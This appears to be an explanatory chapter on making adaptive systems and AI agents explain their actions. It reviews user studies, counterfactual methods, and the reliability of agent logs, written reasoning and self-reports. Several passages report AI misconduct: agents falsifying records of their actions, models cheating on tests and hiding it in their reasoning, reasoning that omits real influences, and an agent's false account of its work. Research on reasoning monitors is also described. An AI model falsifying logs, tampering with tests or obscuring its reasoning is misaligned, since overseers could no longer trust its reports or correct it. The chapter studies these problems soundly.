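*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) tested a partial remedy on a simulated website much like the shop's. The website's manager can add or remove servers and change how many pages include optional extras, such as recommendations. Its reward combines user satisfaction (weight 4), revenue (weight 2) and running costs (weight 1). The researchers trained a separate learner for each of these three goals, added the learners' estimates to choose each action, and showed on a dashboard how much each goal had contributed.

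At one point in their example, the manager left the site unchanged, with adding a server a close second. Satisfaction influenced that choice most, but it would not have been enough without the small contribution of running costs. An engineer who thinks the site needed the server now knows which weight to look at.

In the user study, 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers, used the dashboard to answer eight multiple-choice questions about the manager's decisions. They didn't see the weights. They got 76 percent right, compared with 21 percent for random guessing. They did worst, at 72 percent, on questions about why the manager had made one decision rather than another, and how certain it had been. Only 22 of the 54 correctly answered the control questions about the introductory material, and almost a third found the dashboard hard to learn.

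Guessing is a weak comparison, because somebody with an ordinary graph of traffic and servers could probably have answered some of the questions too. Metzger and colleagues left out a control group, arguing that people without the dashboard would have had no realistic chance. For the journal version, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) split 73 engineers into one group with the dashboard and one without, and also asked how confident they were in their answers.

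Another kind of explanation describes a similar situation in which the system would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of generating such explanations. The test case was a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which a learned program moves bikes between five stations. Its decisions are based on 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather. The researchers chose 100 situations in which the best and worst actions differed greatly, and used each method to explain the program's actions.

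GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network on past data to generate alternative situations. The three versions of RACCER search for them by running the simulation, and the Rewind version does this by changing earlier actions.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Situations that could really occur | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 16 hours | under 1 ms | 82% | 69% |
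| RACCER | none | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

The fast method sometimes produced impossible situations, such as a station with more bikes than it can hold. The slow methods would keep an operator waiting while the problem continued. Even the explanations that changed the fewest features changed 31 percent of them, or about 12 of 38. An operator learns little from being told that the program would have acted differently if a dozen readings had been different.

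Gajcin and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations help people, and they call for user studies. *ACTER* (2024) included one. Participants saw simulated highway crashes and explanations of how other actions would have changed the outcome. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures, perhaps because they required reasoning through a long chain of events.

Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found that most methods for making systems explain themselves are still concepts, with no standard way to evaluate them. They also describe how no method can give an explanation that is both complete and understandable, because a complete one would report all of the system's behaviour, which is too much for anyone to take in.

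### When an explanation is worth the delay

Explanations take time to read, and the system may have to wait. In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020), Li, Cámara and colleagues treat whether to explain as something the system can calculate. Their example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests until real visitors can't reach it. A related paper, *Explanations for human-on-the-loop* (2020), adds that a person who receives an explanation may still judge badly and override a correct decision.

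In simplified form, an explanation is worth giving if

(chance of a right decision with it − chance without it) × cost of a wrong decision > cost of the delay

Suppose the shop's administrator must decide whether a surge is an attack or a successful promotion. She decides correctly 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 90 percent with one. Reading the explanation takes ten minutes, during which the slow site costs the shop $100 an hour, or about $17 in total. If a wrong decision costs $200, the explanation saves an average of 0.2 × $200 = $40, which is more than the delay costs, so the manager should give it. If a wrong decision costs $50, the explanation saves only $10, and the manager should act without it.

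The 70 and the 90 are hard to estimate for an agent. The maker of a manager with four actions could estimate them by testing people on a few recurring situations, but an agent's maker would need such figures for situations nobody has seen before.

### The log, the reasoning and the account afterwards

On Sunday the owner finds that her site is running on a cheaper type of server, and she wants to know why. She can check the log of tool calls and results that the software around the model keeps, read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, and ask the agent to write an account of what it did.

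Only the log is a record of what happened. It shows that at ten past three the agent ran a command that changed the server type, and that the cloud company confirmed the change. It doesn't show why the agent made the change. It can also be incomplete, because the entry for a script may not show what the script did.

The log is also reliable only if the agent can't edit it. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their own actions. The manager's administrator never had to consider this. Other software has to write the agent's log somewhere the agent has no permission to change.

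In 2004, administrators preferred raw output to a polished display. One told Barrett and colleagues that command-line tools seemed "the most truthful and accurate" because graphical tools were buggy and slow to update. Anthropic's automatic reviewer likewise ignores the agent's commentary.

### Does the written reasoning show what drove the action?

The model's later output depends on the text it has already written, so a plan written at one step affects the next. But unlike the autonomic manager's scores, this written reasoning is not a direct record of the computation. The model generates it as output, so researchers have to test whether it matches the computation.

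*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether two models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a clue that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer, the clue had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the clue tended to be longer, so longer reasoning was not a sign of honesty.

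In the shop, the equivalent would be an agent that picks the cheaper servers because of a sentence on the cloud company's sales page, while its reasoning covers only the weekend's traffic.

Both models are old now, and the test may exaggerate the problem for agents. A model can use a clue to a quiz question without writing anything down, but an agent planning a ten-step job has more need to put the plan into words, where a reader can see it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) provides evidence of this. A weaker model looked for cheating, such as tampering with the tests, in a stronger model's programming work. It caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning, and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. METR also relied on written reasoning in its investigation of the Hugging Face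 attack.

When the OpenAI researchers trained the model by penalising reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. The 95 percent figure may therefore be too optimistic for newer models.

An operator can still learn something from the reasoning, but much more when it contains something alarming than when it doesn't. If it contains a plan to get round a file protection, for example, she should believe it and stop the agent.

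### Asking the agent afterwards

The account an agent gives when asked is even weaker evidence. The model writes it like any other text, by continuing the conversation. It can draw on the log and its earlier reasoning if they are still in its input, but it has no stored memory of the computation behind each choice.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a small example of a model's explanation not matching its computation. Anthropic's researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it correctly added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

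Jason Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed the Replit agent's false account instead of testing it. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Weyns and colleagues, 2024) lists confident false statements like this one, and opaque decisions, as risks of putting a language model inside a self-managing system.

The question "What will it do next?" has the same problem. An autonomic manager's next action can be calculated from its policy and the next readings. An agent can write a useful list of its next steps, but it may not follow the list, and the same request may lead to different steps in another run.

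The owner can check a "why" without trusting the agent's word. If she suspects the sales page influenced the agent, she could run the same request on a copy of the site, ten times with the page available and ten times without it. If the agent switches servers in eight runs with the page and one without it, the page was very probably a cause, whatever the reasoning contains. This experiment gives her the what-if explanation. It takes time and a realistic copy, so few people would do it for one odd decision, but a company that runs the same agent for thousands of customers might.

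### What plain language adds

Agents are far better than autonomic systems at explaining through conversation. Metzger and colleagues cite research showing that good explanations take the form of a conversation. Their dashboard did not support this, and they suggested adding a language model. Li and colleagues' survey of generative AI lists other uses for it, such as explaining code and logs, or showing the effects of a change so that the user can correct it.

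This helps the shop's owner more than it would help a professional. She has never configured a server, so a list of a hundred commands means nothing to her. She can ask whether the change affects card payments, get a one-sentence answer, and ask again if she doesn't understand it, which an administrator in 2004 could not do with a log file.

The convenience comes with the conflict that Beyer and colleagues describe. A five-line summary of a hundred commands leaves out most of them, possibly including the one that made a folder public. It would help if each line pointed to the log entries behind it, so that she or a separate program could check at least the entries that changed something.

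Whether explanations help people catch errors depends on what they contain. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a display of verifiable facts, such as the earlier steps and the origin of the data, more than halved unsafe approvals. The display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, however, raised people's confidence when they were wrong.

Some of that confidence seems to come from the amount of text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

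People also misjudge their own performance when they work with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), AI help improved people's scores on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but they overestimated how well they had done. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged themselves less accurately. The study did not test explanations, but it is a reason to distrust surveys in which people report that an explanation helped them.

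The rule for deciding when an explanation is worth the delay also applies to permission prompts. Hossain and colleagues' best display took 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which is about 28 cents for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour. The display cut unsafe approvals by about 31 percentage points. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, it would prevent one unsafe approval in about 3,250 requests, at a cost of roughly $900 in reading time, not counting the extra harmless requests that people refused. It may prevent fewer in practice, because people are probably less alert when unsafe requests are rare.

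Given the extra reading time, fully explaining every command makes little sense for a small shop, but explaining the few that nobody can reverse does. If one of these comes up in a weekend, reading its explanation would take the owner 17 extra seconds at the wedding.
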